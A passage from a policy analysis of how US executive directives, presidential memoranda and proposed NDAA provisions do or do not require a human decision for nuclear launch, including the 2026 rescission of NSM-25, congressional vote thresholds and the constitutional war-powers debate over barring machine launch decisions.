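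The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover software that scores warnings, ranks options or writes briefings. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted the proposal, it could bring some of the software that informs nuclear decisions under review without mentioning nuclear weapons.

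### Waivers

The directive also allows the deputy secretary to waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials involved in them. The waiver doesn't remove the duty to allow for human judgement or to follow the law of war. But it has no time limit, and the deputy secretary doesn't have to tell Congress about it. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The public therefore has no good way to judge how often the Pentagon reviews a weapon or skips the review.

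The Department of Homeland Security went further in September 2026, when it revised its AI directive so that its chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including the list of prohibited uses. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the officer must consult colleagues and document the reasons, and can't waive a law or a government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". That is too strong for most office rules, which need exceptions, but it seems about right for a rule against autonomous launch, because a single exception could allow the launch that the rule exists to prevent.

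### What the 2026 memorandum removed

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework of prohibited uses, but that framework was written to put NSM-25 into effect, and it is hard to see what "associated guidance" would mean if it excluded the framework. The nuclear prohibition therefore almost certainly ended that day. The public text of the new memorandum contains no replacement and doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

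Nothing public suggests that Trump set out to drop the nuclear rule. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) criticizes NSM-25 for burdening the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and leaving the military dependent on single suppliers. The new administration seems to have dropped the prohibition because it was issued together with policies the administration disliked.

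Experts disagree about how much the memorandum changed overall. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, stated its view in the headline *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Horowitz, although he served in Biden's Pentagon, found "more continuity than change" in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations. He points to the requirement that commanders stay accountable for AI along a human chain of command. He may be right about the memorandum as a whole, but accountability doesn't replace the lost prohibition, because a commander can be fully accountable for a machine that launches by itself.

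The prohibition could return in any of three documents due by 3 September, 90 days after Trump ordered them: a classified annex, a policy for governing AI in national security systems, and a revision of Directive 3000.09. As the deadline arrived, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, urged the Pentagon to build human control into the revision. A month later, there was still no public sign of a revised directive. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the text without publishing it. People without a clearance can't know whether the annex has a nuclear clause.

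In June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had asked the defence secretary what the revision would contain. His six sets of questions were about friendly fire, harm to civilians, enemy manipulation and weapons on allied territory (Gallego, 2026). None was about nuclear weapons, which suggests that even the directive's critics don't look to it for a nuclear rule.

### The posture review that did not come

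The Pentagon decided not to write a new posture review, which would have been the natural place to renew or drop the 2022 sentence. Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, told Congress in March 2026 that the administration was thinking instead about "a nuclear strategy", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, reports that two weeks later a second official confirmed the choice of a "nuclear strategy review". Creedon, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Trump’s nuclear review*, call it a "close hold mini review", meaning few people will see it. Several of them had recommended such a review, so they are not hostile to it.

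Colby has described part of the work as a "relook at the employment guidance", the instructions for planning nuclear strikes, and said it concerned the STRATCOM commander's responsibilities and the secretary's authorities. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) quotes him without mentioning AI. The work is expected to add options for limited strikes in regional wars, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) calls a stark shift. Planning software such as the option ranker would then have more options to sort.

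The review was still unfinished in September. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that Colby and Admiral Correll have said declaratory policy will stay the same. Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons, and it isn't clear that it includes a promise about the roles of humans and machines. The 2022 sentence is in the posture review that the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) identifies as the last formal one, and no one has publicly withdrawn it. The best evidence that it remained policy under Trump is that Cotton repeated it in March 2025, but he no longer runs STRATCOM.

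| Document | Who issued it | What it requires for nuclear launch | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Defence secretary | A human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Not publicly withdrawn or replaced |
| NSM-25 and its framework, 2024 | President | No use of AI to remove that human | Rescinded on 5 June 2026 |
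| Directive 3000.09, 2023 edition | Deputy defence secretary | Nothing specific | Revision due 3 September; none made public |
| NSPM-11, 2026 | President | Nothing in the public text | In force; contents of its classified annex unknown |

### What policy does well

Executive policy suits much of the work of a nuclear rule because it can be changed quickly. If STRATCOM found that a new warning program mistook a certain kind of satellite re-entry for a missile, the secretary could order the program switched off that day and set new tests the following week. Congress might need until the next annual defence bill to act.

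A directive can also go into detail that legislators would rarely attempt. Directive 3000.09 requires that trained operators can readily understand a weapon's controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. It requires retesting after software changes to check that no safety feature has degraded. A version for nuclear command could specify which analyst must see the raw radar data before a program's score reaches a conference call, and what that analyst should do if the data and the score disagree. Those pages could be classified, since an enemy who knew what the analyst checks would know what to fake.

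The executive can also update policy as the technology changes, at least in principle. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be out of date six months after someone writes it. Trump's order for yearly reviews of the directive is a sensible answer. But more than a decade passed between the first edition of Directive 3000.09 and its 2023 replacement, which Lawfare judged "substantively not that different from the original". Horowitz defends the current version by saying that his team wrote it to accommodate new technology. Rounds's argument also applies mainly to definitions, testing methods and lists of approved systems, and not to the requirement that a person decide on a launch, which better models don't make outdated.

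### The official it restrains

A presidential memorandum constrains nearly everyone. STRATCOM's commander can't repeal it, and neither can a contractor or an under secretary who wants a faster system. But the president can, and only he can order a launch. If he told STRATCOM to switch on a pre-armed launcher in a crisis, his lawyers could argue that he had amended the memorandum, not broken it. He could also give that order in secret. The defence secretary can likewise amend or repeal a departmental directive, unless the president has ordered otherwise.

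Repeal would matter most where only policy keeps a capable machine from acting on its own. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius attack drones, which can reportedly find and track targets by themselves but are designed and operated to wait for a person to approve each strike. If the Pentagon built nuclear software that could carry out the whole sequence from warning to launch order, but relied on a memorandum to keep it advisory, a president could turn it into an autonomous launch system about as quickly as he could change the memorandum. If the software had no launch function, he would have to wait for engineers to build one.

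The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic shows another drawback of leaving the rule in policy. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted the model for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. NSPM-11 now tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, asks in the Nguyen and Horowitz assessment who gets to set the limits on use: the company, the executive's own reading of "lawful", the courts or Congress. If a supplier may insist only on lawful use, the president could on his own lift a memorandum's ban on using its product for nuclear launch, but he could not lift a ban set by statute.

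Presidents have strong reasons of their own to keep the rule, since a machine that launched by itself would take away their sole authority to order a launch. This probably explains why administrations of both parties have endorsed human control. That incentive offers less protection against the pre-armed launcher, which a frightened president might see as a way to ensure that his orders are carried out after his death. It also doesn't protect against carelessness, which is the more likely explanation for what happened in June 2026.

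Two months after signing NSM-25, Biden signed the defence bill containing section 1638(b), the milder statement of policy. Trump could cancel the prohibition in NSM-25 by himself, but he would need Congress to repeal the statement, which is still law.

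## Setting the rule by statute

Section 1638(b) forbids nothing, so it protects much less than the prohibition that Trump cancelled in June. Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill with an outright ban on using AI for the decision to launch. In early December, congressional negotiators were still working on the final bill and had not published a text showing whether it kept the ban.

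### Five ways to word it

The mildest provision Congress can write into a law is a "sense of Congress", which states its opinion. For example, a law could include the sentence "It is the sense of Congress that a human should decide on any nuclear launch", but no official would have to act on it. The provision has no expiry date, but this makes little difference because it isn't binding. Members can use such a provision to gauge support for an idea before they try something stronger.

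A statement of policy, such as section 1638(b), is Congress's declaration of US policy and stands until Congress repeals it. Pentagon lawyers can use it to interpret vaguer laws, and a senator can ask a general at a hearing why a programme departs from it. A programme manager who ordered the pre-armed launcher would be acting against that policy, but he could argue that he had broken no prohibition.

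Congress can stop an official from buying an AI launch system by denying money for it. Federal agencies may spend only what Congress gives them, so the official's office couldn't lawfully pay the contractor. The Antideficiency Act lets prosecutors charge an official who knowingly overspends.

Most of these limits last only as long as the money they apply to. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted a defence spending bill for the fiscal year ending on 30 September 2027. A limit on the funds in that bill would expire when the funds do, which is a little later for research and procurement money because it usually stays available for more than one year. Congress would then have to renew the limit. The limit might also never take effect, because if Congress can't agree on a spending bill, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which extends the previous year's spending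 and terms without the new limit. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warned in November that the risk of a year-long continuing resolution for the Pentagon had risen.

Funding limits also work better against building a system than against using it, because an installed launcher costs almost nothing to switch on. Markey and Lieu's bill denies money for the launch itself, which is the cheapest step.

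Congress spent the autumn of 2026 arguing over a limit on funding for Trump's war with Iran. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, said his party's proposal would probably bar money for offensive operations but allow self-defence, evacuations and anything Congress authorised, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026). The administration describes most of its operations against Iran as defensive, so Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, called the limit "a fiction" in Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems* (2026). Kennedy had a reason to play the limit down, because he was trying to show that his party could live with it, but he identified a real weakness. A limit does little to restrain an executive that can classify its own conduct. An executive could more easily label a launcher "subject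 to meaningful human control" than claim that a person had turned a key when nobody had.

To create a permanent prohibition, Congress writes that an official "may not" do something and sets no end date. It often places such rules in the United States Code, the official collection of permanent federal laws, where they are easy to find. Rules outside the Code are equally binding, so the words "may not" and the absence of an expiry date matter more than placement. The ban in S. 4784, the Senate committee's bill, is worded as a prohibition. The same part of the bill would also write the review process from Directive 3000.09 into law, as the Arms Control Association notes, so the deputy secretary could no longer abolish it by signing a new edition of the directive.

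Congress can also attach a penalty, such as a fine or a prison term. The penalty would be useful years before any launch, when a contractor or a colonel who is asked to connect software to the launch system could refuse on the grounds that this is a crime. It would be useless against someone who had already started a nuclear war, so the offence has to cover building and installing the system as well as using it.

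| Form | Typical words | What it obliges | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of Congress | "It is the sense of Congress that" | Nothing | No set date |
| Statement of policy | "It is the policy of the United States that" | No specific act; guides officials and lawyers | On repeal |
| One-year funding limitation | "None of the funds may be used to" | Officials may not spend the money on the named activity | When the money expires, unless Congress renews it |
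| Permanent prohibition | "The Secretary may not" | The named officials may not do the act | On repeal, or if a court strikes it down |
| Prohibition with penalties | "Whoever does so shall be fined or imprisoned" | The same, with punishment for violators | On repeal, or if a court strikes it down |

While it lasts, a one-year funding limit may deter officials more than a permanent prohibition with no penalty, because those who violate the limit can be punished under the Antideficiency Act.

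### From the 2023 bill to the committee's ban

The first attempt had sponsors from both parties, the Democrats Markey, Lieu and Representative Don Beyer and the Republican Ken Buck. Neither their 2023 bill nor an amendment to the annual defence bill became law. The amendment had the better chance, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, while most stand-alone bills never get a vote. Section 1638 became law that way in December 2024, as part of the fiscal 2025 NDAA, but by then the text was a statement of policy.

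The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic revived the subject in 2026. Slotkin introduced the first bill in March. Several more followed in June, including Gillibrand's on 2 June and Coons and Reed's on 8 June. The committee finished its draft on 10 June and included most of the Coons–Reed text. Two days is very little time for a committee to consider a bill, so the senators had presumably settled the wording beforehand.

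Republicans held the committee majority and could have left out the text from Reed, the senior Democrat. They accepted it into the base text, the version the committee starts from, so its supporters didn't have to win a separate vote to add the nuclear ban. The rest of the package probably helped. The Arms Control Association describes a framework that largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and directs it to "maximize uses" of the technology. A Republican who wanted more military AI could vote for that and accept a nuclear ban in exchange. The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9, and its chairman, Roger Wicker, reported it to the Senate on 15 June.

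### Held up by other disputes

In the Senate, a minority can block a vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate, a step called cloture. Cloture can be needed even to start work on a bill. On 14 July the motion to take up S. 4784 got 50 votes to 46, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Senators tried again to bring the bill up on 20, 23 and 27 July, and LegiScan lists no later action.

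Democrats opposed starting debate for reasons unrelated to AI. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the operations against Iran and the bill's total cost. Their opposition also held up the nuclear ban, which two senior Democrats had written.

The House of Representatives made faster progress with its version, H.R. 8800. Its Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, with several Democrats joining all the Republicans, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The full House passed it on 22 July, but almost along party lines. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, gives the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk gives 219 to 206. The House also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which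 would tighten voter identification rules, before sending the bill to the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act, so for a time the nuclear launch rule depended partly on the dispute over voter identification.

It isn't clear that the House bill has a matching nuclear clause. MeriTalk's accounts of its AI provisions describe a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for getting AI models into use faster, but don't mention a ban on AI launch decisions. They are short summaries of a very long bill and could have left one out, though a ban would be an odd omission from a list of AI provisions. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid, which fits a Senate-only ban but doesn't prove it.

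A match matters because negotiators from both chambers have to merge the two bills into one, and a provision in both has a better chance of surviving. The incident-reporting programme has that advantage, since the Senate committee also wants a repository of AI failures and near misses. But agreement between the chambers doesn't guarantee survival. Both bills would make it easier for the armed services to repair their own equipment, yet the House committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, doubted that major reforms would make the final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The Senate draft also proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems, but by early December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether the bill would back the Pentagon's version.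 A nuclear ban only in the Senate's text would be easier to trade away than either, although it costs nothing and has no obvious industry opponent.

### The bill in December

In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put limits on military AI in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, leaving the outgoing Republican majorities only weeks to finish the bill. According to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Kaine told reporters he expected the NDAA and the year's defence spending to "get resolved at the same time", which would tie the AI provisions to the arguments about money and Iran.

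On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a vote on a shell bill, a placeholder to be filled in later with temporary government funding and possibly the NDAA. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* that Thune thought the NDAA had come together well enough to pass and expected a text as early as that weekend. Existing funding ran out on 11 December. Kennedy thought the spending deal was "90% there", but it still needed White House approval, and he said a veto would upset the negotiations.

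So on 4 December, the date of Richman's report, it was still undecided whether the ban would become law. If the final bill leaves the ban out, section 1638(b) remains the only American statute on AI and nuclear launch. If Congress passes no defence bill before its term ends in early January, S. 4784 lapses along with all the stand-alone bills of 2026, and their sponsors have to introduce them again.

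### Counting the votes

A statute lasts longer than a directive because more people have to agree to repeal it. The table shows how many, assuming every member votes.

| Action | House (435 members) | Senate (100 members) | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue or cancel a presidential memorandum | None | None | Signature |
| Pass the ban | 218 | 60 to end debate, then 51 | Signature |
| Pass the ban over a veto | 290 | 67 | Opposed |
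| Repeal the ban | 218 | 60 to end debate, then 51 | Signature |
| Repeal the ban over a veto | 290 | 67 | Opposed |

For a directive issued by the Pentagon, the signature can be that of the defence secretary or his deputy.

Repealing a ban takes the same votes as passing one, which favors whoever supports the existing law. It takes 41 senators to block a ban, and once the ban is law, any 41 can prevent its repeal, even if the president, the whole House and the other 59 senators want it repealed. If the president also wants to keep the ban, 146 representatives or 34 senators are enough to sustain his veto of a repeal. By contrast, Trump cancelled the prohibition in NSM-25 without a vote in Congress.

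The next Congress improves the sponsors' chances of passing a ban but probably not of overriding a veto. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If they all supported the ban, they would have a House majority and need only four Republican senators to end debate. Four seems achievable, since Republicans on the Armed Services Committee accepted the same ban in June. Overriding a veto would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Beyer, one of the 2023 sponsors, now co-chairs a cross-party AI caucus in the House, but in November it had only a little over two dozen members from both parties combined.

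The president's opposition can also stop a measure before he has to veto it. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, rejected restrictions on the Iran war, saying he wouldn't support any measure Trump opposed. Members do sometimes defy a president over the defence bill. At the turn of 2021 they overrode Trump's veto of that year's NDAA, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. But they were saving an entire defence bill, and they might not override a veto to keep one sentence about AI.

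The vote counts also make the ban look more secure than it is, because Congress rarely votes on such a clause separately. Attaching the ban to the NDAA makes it easier to pass, since a president who wanted to stop it would have to veto a bill worth more than a trillion dollars. But a later Congress could repeal it with one line in another enormous bill. Senators who wanted to keep the ban would then have to block the whole defence bill, and some would decide that it wasn't worth it. The ban's survival often depends on a handful of negotiators noticing the line and insisting on its removal.

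Even so, opponents of a statutory ban have to publish the repeal and get both chambers to pass it, which gives reporters and advocates some chance to object. If the ban were only a classified directive, a president could cancel it in secret by issuing another.

### The same votes protect a mistake

Requiring an act of Congress to change a rule protects it from repeal but also makes its mistakes harder to correct. Suppose Congress enacts Slotkin's ban, and a government lawyer reads "execution" broadly enough to outlaw the order relay. The secretary could clarify a directive the same day, but he would have to ask Congress to amend a statute, and the crews would have to work without the tool in the meantime.

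A definition can also be too narrow. If Congress defines AI so that it excludes a launcher built from clocks and relays, the omission stays until 218 representatives, 60 senators and a president agree to fix it. Some senators might try to use the amendment to extend the ban to targeting or warning, others might try to add exceptions, and supporters of the existing text might block any change for fear of losing what they have.

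Errors in a statute are less serious because the annual defence bill gives Congress a regular opportunity to make technical corrections. An uncontroversial correction might take about a year, but a dispute over an unrelated provision can delay the whole bill, as the 2026 bill shows. Even a year is a long time if the error has disabled a safety feature.

A drafter could put a sunset on the definitions alone, so that Congress has to revisit them every few years while the ban itself stays in force. This is risky because, if Congress missed the deadline, the ban would contain an undefined term, and the executive's lawyers would be the first to interpret it. Letting the defence secretary update the definitions by regulation would be faster, but he could then define "decision" so narrowly that the ban no longer restrained him.

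The better solution is to keep anything likely to become outdated out of the prohibition. A ban that requires a human decision at the time of launch, whatever the technology, doesn't depend on what AI means in 2026. Congress can leave testing methods and lists of approved software to directives, and require the secretary to report changes. The secretary could then correct a mistake in the testing rules quickly but couldn't change the ban. People would still argue about what counts as a "decision", and a court or Congress might eventually have to settle it, but the argument wouldn't start again with each new kind of software.

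### Whether a statute is redundant

Official policy already keeps a human in the loop, so opponents can object that a ban adds nothing. If the Pentagon doesn't intend to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, Congress would be using its time and risking a badly worded law to forbid something that won't happen. The sponsors reply that policy can change.

This objection was reasonable in December 2024, when section 1638(b) looked like a weaker copy of the prohibition in NSM-25. Eighteen months later, only section 1638(b) remained. The NSM-25 prohibition had been lost in a routine removal of a previous president's policies, so the sponsors' case for a statute didn't depend on a reckless president.

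Their reply doesn't support every kind of statute, though. Congress can change its mind too, and a one-year funding limit expires unless Congress renews it, so it could end sooner than a directive that stays in force until it is canceled. A sense of Congress would outlast a change in policy but wouldn't bind anyone. If the worry is that policy can change, the sponsors need a permanent prohibition.

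Officials who call the ban redundant also have to explain what they would lose by accepting it. A statute with the same content as the policy would take away only their freedom to change the policy, and if they want to keep that freedom, the ban isn't redundant. They may have good reasons to want that freedom for technical details, such as how analysts check a warning program, but those reasons don't apply to whether a person decides on a launch.

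A more serious concern is that a narrow statute could weaken a wider policy. The Pentagon's 2022 commitment covers actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, whereas the committee's ban covers only the decision to launch or detonate. Once the ban is law, officials could argue that Congress considered the question and chose to prohibit only that last step. They might then drop the promise about informing the president, or let it lapse, and cite the statute as proof that the important part was safe. The 2022 commitment would be easy to drop because no one has formally renewed it.

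Congress could prevent that argument by stating in one more sentence that the ban sets a minimum and doesn't authorise any use of AI that policy forbids. A president could still relax the policy, but couldn't claim that Congress had approved.

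## Whether Congress can bind the president on nuclear weapons

A president who wanted to ignore a statutory ban could claim that Congress had no power to pass it. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and government lawyers have long argued that this includes the power to make some military decisions that Congress cannot restrict. No court has ruled on whether using a nuclear weapon is one of them. Congress can probably forbid a machine to make the decision, but its legal case is weakest when the president claims to be defending the country from attack, which is also when a president would be most tempted to use such a machine.

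### Who holds which war powers

Article II of the Constitution makes the president commander in chief but barely defines the role's powers. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies, provide a navy, make rules to govern and regulate both, and control their funding. An early draft let Congress "make" war, but the framers changed the verb to "declare", apparently so that a president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote.

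Lawyers on both sides accept some limits. Congress can't put someone else at the top of the chain of command. A president can respond to an attack without Congress's approval, as the Supreme Court confirmed when it upheld Lincoln's blockade of southern ports in the Civil War. Congress could probably end the production of nuclear weapons by refusing to pay for them, according to the Congressional Research Service memorandum *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (Mulligan, 2017). Mulligan finds no clear answer on whether Congress can restrict how the president uses a weapon it has already paid for.

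### Jackson's three categories

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his government to take over private steel mills to keep them producing. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and added an opinion of his own, which later courts have used to sort disputes between presidents and Congress:

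- When Congress has authorised what the president does, his power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has said nothing, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where both branches may have some power.
- When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him the power exclusively, so that Congress can't legislate on the matter at all.

A president who ordered a launch today could argue that Congress had authorised it. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) cites a law that lets him have nuclear weapons delivered to the Pentagon "for such use as" he considers necessary for national defence. Almost everyone accepts that he could respond to a sudden nuclear attack even without that law. If Congress banned letting a machine make the launch decision and he did so anyway, his legal authority would be at its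 weakest, and his lawyers would have to show that the Constitution denies Congress power over that choice.

History supports Congress's power to limit how the president conducts war. Lederman and Barron (2008), in *The Commander In Chief At The Lowest Ebb*, found that Congress had helped set the terms of battle for two centuries, and that presidents had generally accepted its limits until recently. The Supreme Court has also held presidents to statutes in wartime. In 1804 it ruled that the seizure of a ship during a naval conflict with France was unlawful because it went further than Congress had allowed, although the president might have had the power if Congress had not legislated on the matter. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) it rejected President George W. Bush's military tribunals for a similar reason. Mulligan found no case in which a court struck down a law for intruding on the president's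 power to conduct military operations.

That record favors Congress, but the cases concerned ships, prisoners and steel mills. Mulligan points out that the laws in the French conflict limited which vessels the navy could seize but left the choice of weapons open. In *Hamdan* itself, the Court quoted with approval a Civil War-era justice who wrote that "Congress cannot direct the conduct of campaigns". The Court didn't need that statement to decide the case, so the statement doesn't bind later courts, but a president's lawyers would surely quote it. They could also cite a 2015 decision that for the first time let a president defy a statute in foreign relations. That decision concerned the recognition of foreign territory, not war, but it shows that the president has some exclusive powers.

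### What the executive branch claims

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the rest of the executive branch what the law allows, made the broadest claim shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It told the president that decisions about the amount of force to use against terrorists, and about the method, timing and nature of the response, were "for the President alone to make". If that were right, the president could disregard a law on how to decide a nuclear launch whenever he thought it hampered his response. The department said in 2009 that some of the office's opinions from that period no longer necessarily reflected its views, but it had not withdrawn this one as of Mulligan's memorandum.

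Other opinions claim less. In 1941, eleven years before *Youngstown*, Attorney General Robert Jackson wrote that the commander in chief could "dispose of troops and equipment" as best promoted the country's safety. That sentence describes a presidential power but doesn't say that Congress can't limit it. In 1996 the Office of Legal Counsel objected to a bill that would have stopped the president from putting American troops under United Nations command. It conceded that Congress could write general rules for the military but said those rules could not "unduly constrain" the president's decisions in the field, including his choice of who commands.

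Presidents of both parties have made such objections, so the sponsors of a nuclear ban should expect one from whoever is in office. In *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?*, Deeks and Waxman (2023), two law professors with government experience in national security law, call arguments for exclusive presidential control over tactics "often overstated". They think Congress probably has significant power over tactical decisions, possibly including nuclear launches. Rudesill (2021), in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control*, says that most scholars and judges believe the two branches share the war powers, but that the presidential view is unusually common among the officials who work on nuclear weapons, who would be among the first to interpret a ban.

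### A law against using nuclear weapons first

The oldest proposals would restrict the president himself. In 1972 Senator William Fulbright proposed barring the president from using nuclear weapons without a declaration of war, unless Congress explicitly agreed beforehand or an enemy had already used nuclear weapons or irrevocably launched them. A simpler first-use bill from Markey and Lieu, who later wrote the 2023 bill on autonomous launch, would require a declaration of war that expressly authorises the strike, unless the president determines that an enemy has already launched a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally. When they reintroduced it in January 2019, it had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate, according to Whitlark (2019).

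Such a law would take a real choice away from the president. If he believed that an enemy was fuelling nuclear missiles and that only a nuclear strike could destroy them in time, he would have to wait for Congress or break the law. One legal scholar whom Mulligan quotes compares this to Congress ordering a particular unit from one hill to another during a battle. Supporters reply that Congress decides whether the country has nuclear weapons, so it can also decide what they are for.

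In 1972, Senator Jacob Javits had no doubt that Congress could keep a weapon out of the arsenal, but he thought that once Congress had put it there, the decision whether and how to use it might belong to the commander in chief. The Senate rejected Fulbright's amendment 68 to 10, with 22 senators not voting, an unusually high number. Rudesill considers the defeat weak evidence on the constitutional question, because senators were also worried about the drafting and about NATO, which relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first to deter a Soviet invasion.

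### A law against a machine's decision

A ban on machine decisions restricts something else, as the table shows.

| | Law against first use | Law against a machine's decision |
|---|---|---|
| What the president loses | Striking first without Congress's agreement | Letting a machine decide for him |
| What he can still do | Retaliate against a nuclear attack | Order any strike he could order before |
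| Once an enemy has launched nuclear weapons | No longer applies | Still applies |
| Main constitutional objection | Congress is choosing his weapons during a war | Congress is choosing who may act for him |

Supporters of the machine ban can say that it leaves the president free to order a strike with any weapon, on any target, at any time. Deeks and Waxman expect some to argue that the ban even protects the chain of command he heads.

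The ban also resembles laws that already bind presidents. Congress requires the president to approve covert operations in a written finding and the executive to get a judge's permission for some surveillance. Rudesill uses these laws as models for a nuclear statute because they regulate how the government reaches a decision but leave the decision to the executive. A rule that a person must decide on a launch is much less demanding than his proposal, which would have the president's senior advisers review any nuclear strike when time allows.

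A ban on launches by machines intrudes on the president's power more than a first-use law does in one respect, because it still applies when enemy missiles are on their way. Deeks and Waxman make this point about Markey and Lieu's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* of 2023, which would cover a launch even after the United States had been hit. The president's own constitutional power is strongest when the country is under attack. The ban hardly matters to a president who is alive and can reach his commanders, since he can give the order himself, but it does matter if he expects to be dead or out of contact.

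### The president who wants to delegate in advance

Suppose a president fears a surprise strike on Washington and tells STRATCOM to switch on the pre-armed launcher, which Congress has banned. His lawyers could argue that the power to command includes choosing who acts for him. An attorney general told President Buchanan in 1860 that it was his right to decide "what officer shall perform any particular duty", and the 1996 opinion on United Nations command took the same position. Deeks and Waxman think the executive would very likely conclude that the president may choose any actor he wants, which could logically include a machine.

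That argument relies on opinions about officers and "personnel", but a machine isn't an officer whom the president can appoint, question or discipline. It is equipment, and deciding what equipment the forces have is among Congress's least disputed powers. The president's lawyers would have to contradict themselves, treating the launcher as a subordinate to claim the right to appoint it and as an ordinary weapon to claim the right to use it.

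A 1981 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel gives them better support. The office accepted that Congress can stop a president from delegating a duty that a statute gives him. It also said that he can't delegate his ultimate responsibility as commander in chief, but that he can make arrangements with his "civilian and military subordinates" so that the chain of command works quickly in a crisis. Deeks and Waxman infer that the answer depends on where the power to launch comes from. If the president can launch only because a statute authorises him to, Congress can forbid him to delegate the decision. If he relies on his own constitutional power to defend the country from attack, which is what the pre-armed launcher is designed to do, his case for delegating is stronger.

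Delegating nuclear decisions in advance has a precedent. A 1956 policy paper, reproduced in Wellerstein's *NSC 5602/1* (2020), left any advance authorisation to the president. President Dwight Eisenhower approved guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) and later releases. According to Burr's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001), the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command, among others, could use nuclear weapons if there was no time or no way to reach the president. They could do so in response to a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault, nuclear or conventional, on American forces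 abroad, so a commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war in response to a conventional invasion.

Eisenhower worked hard to limit the risk of delegating nuclear authority in advance. He revised the drafts so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he said that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or whoever was acting in his place. Files suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the instructions. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, cited unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed. Rudesill cites a Cold War estimate that advance delegation and automation together would have allowed nearly half of American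 strategic weapons to be fired without a presidential decision.

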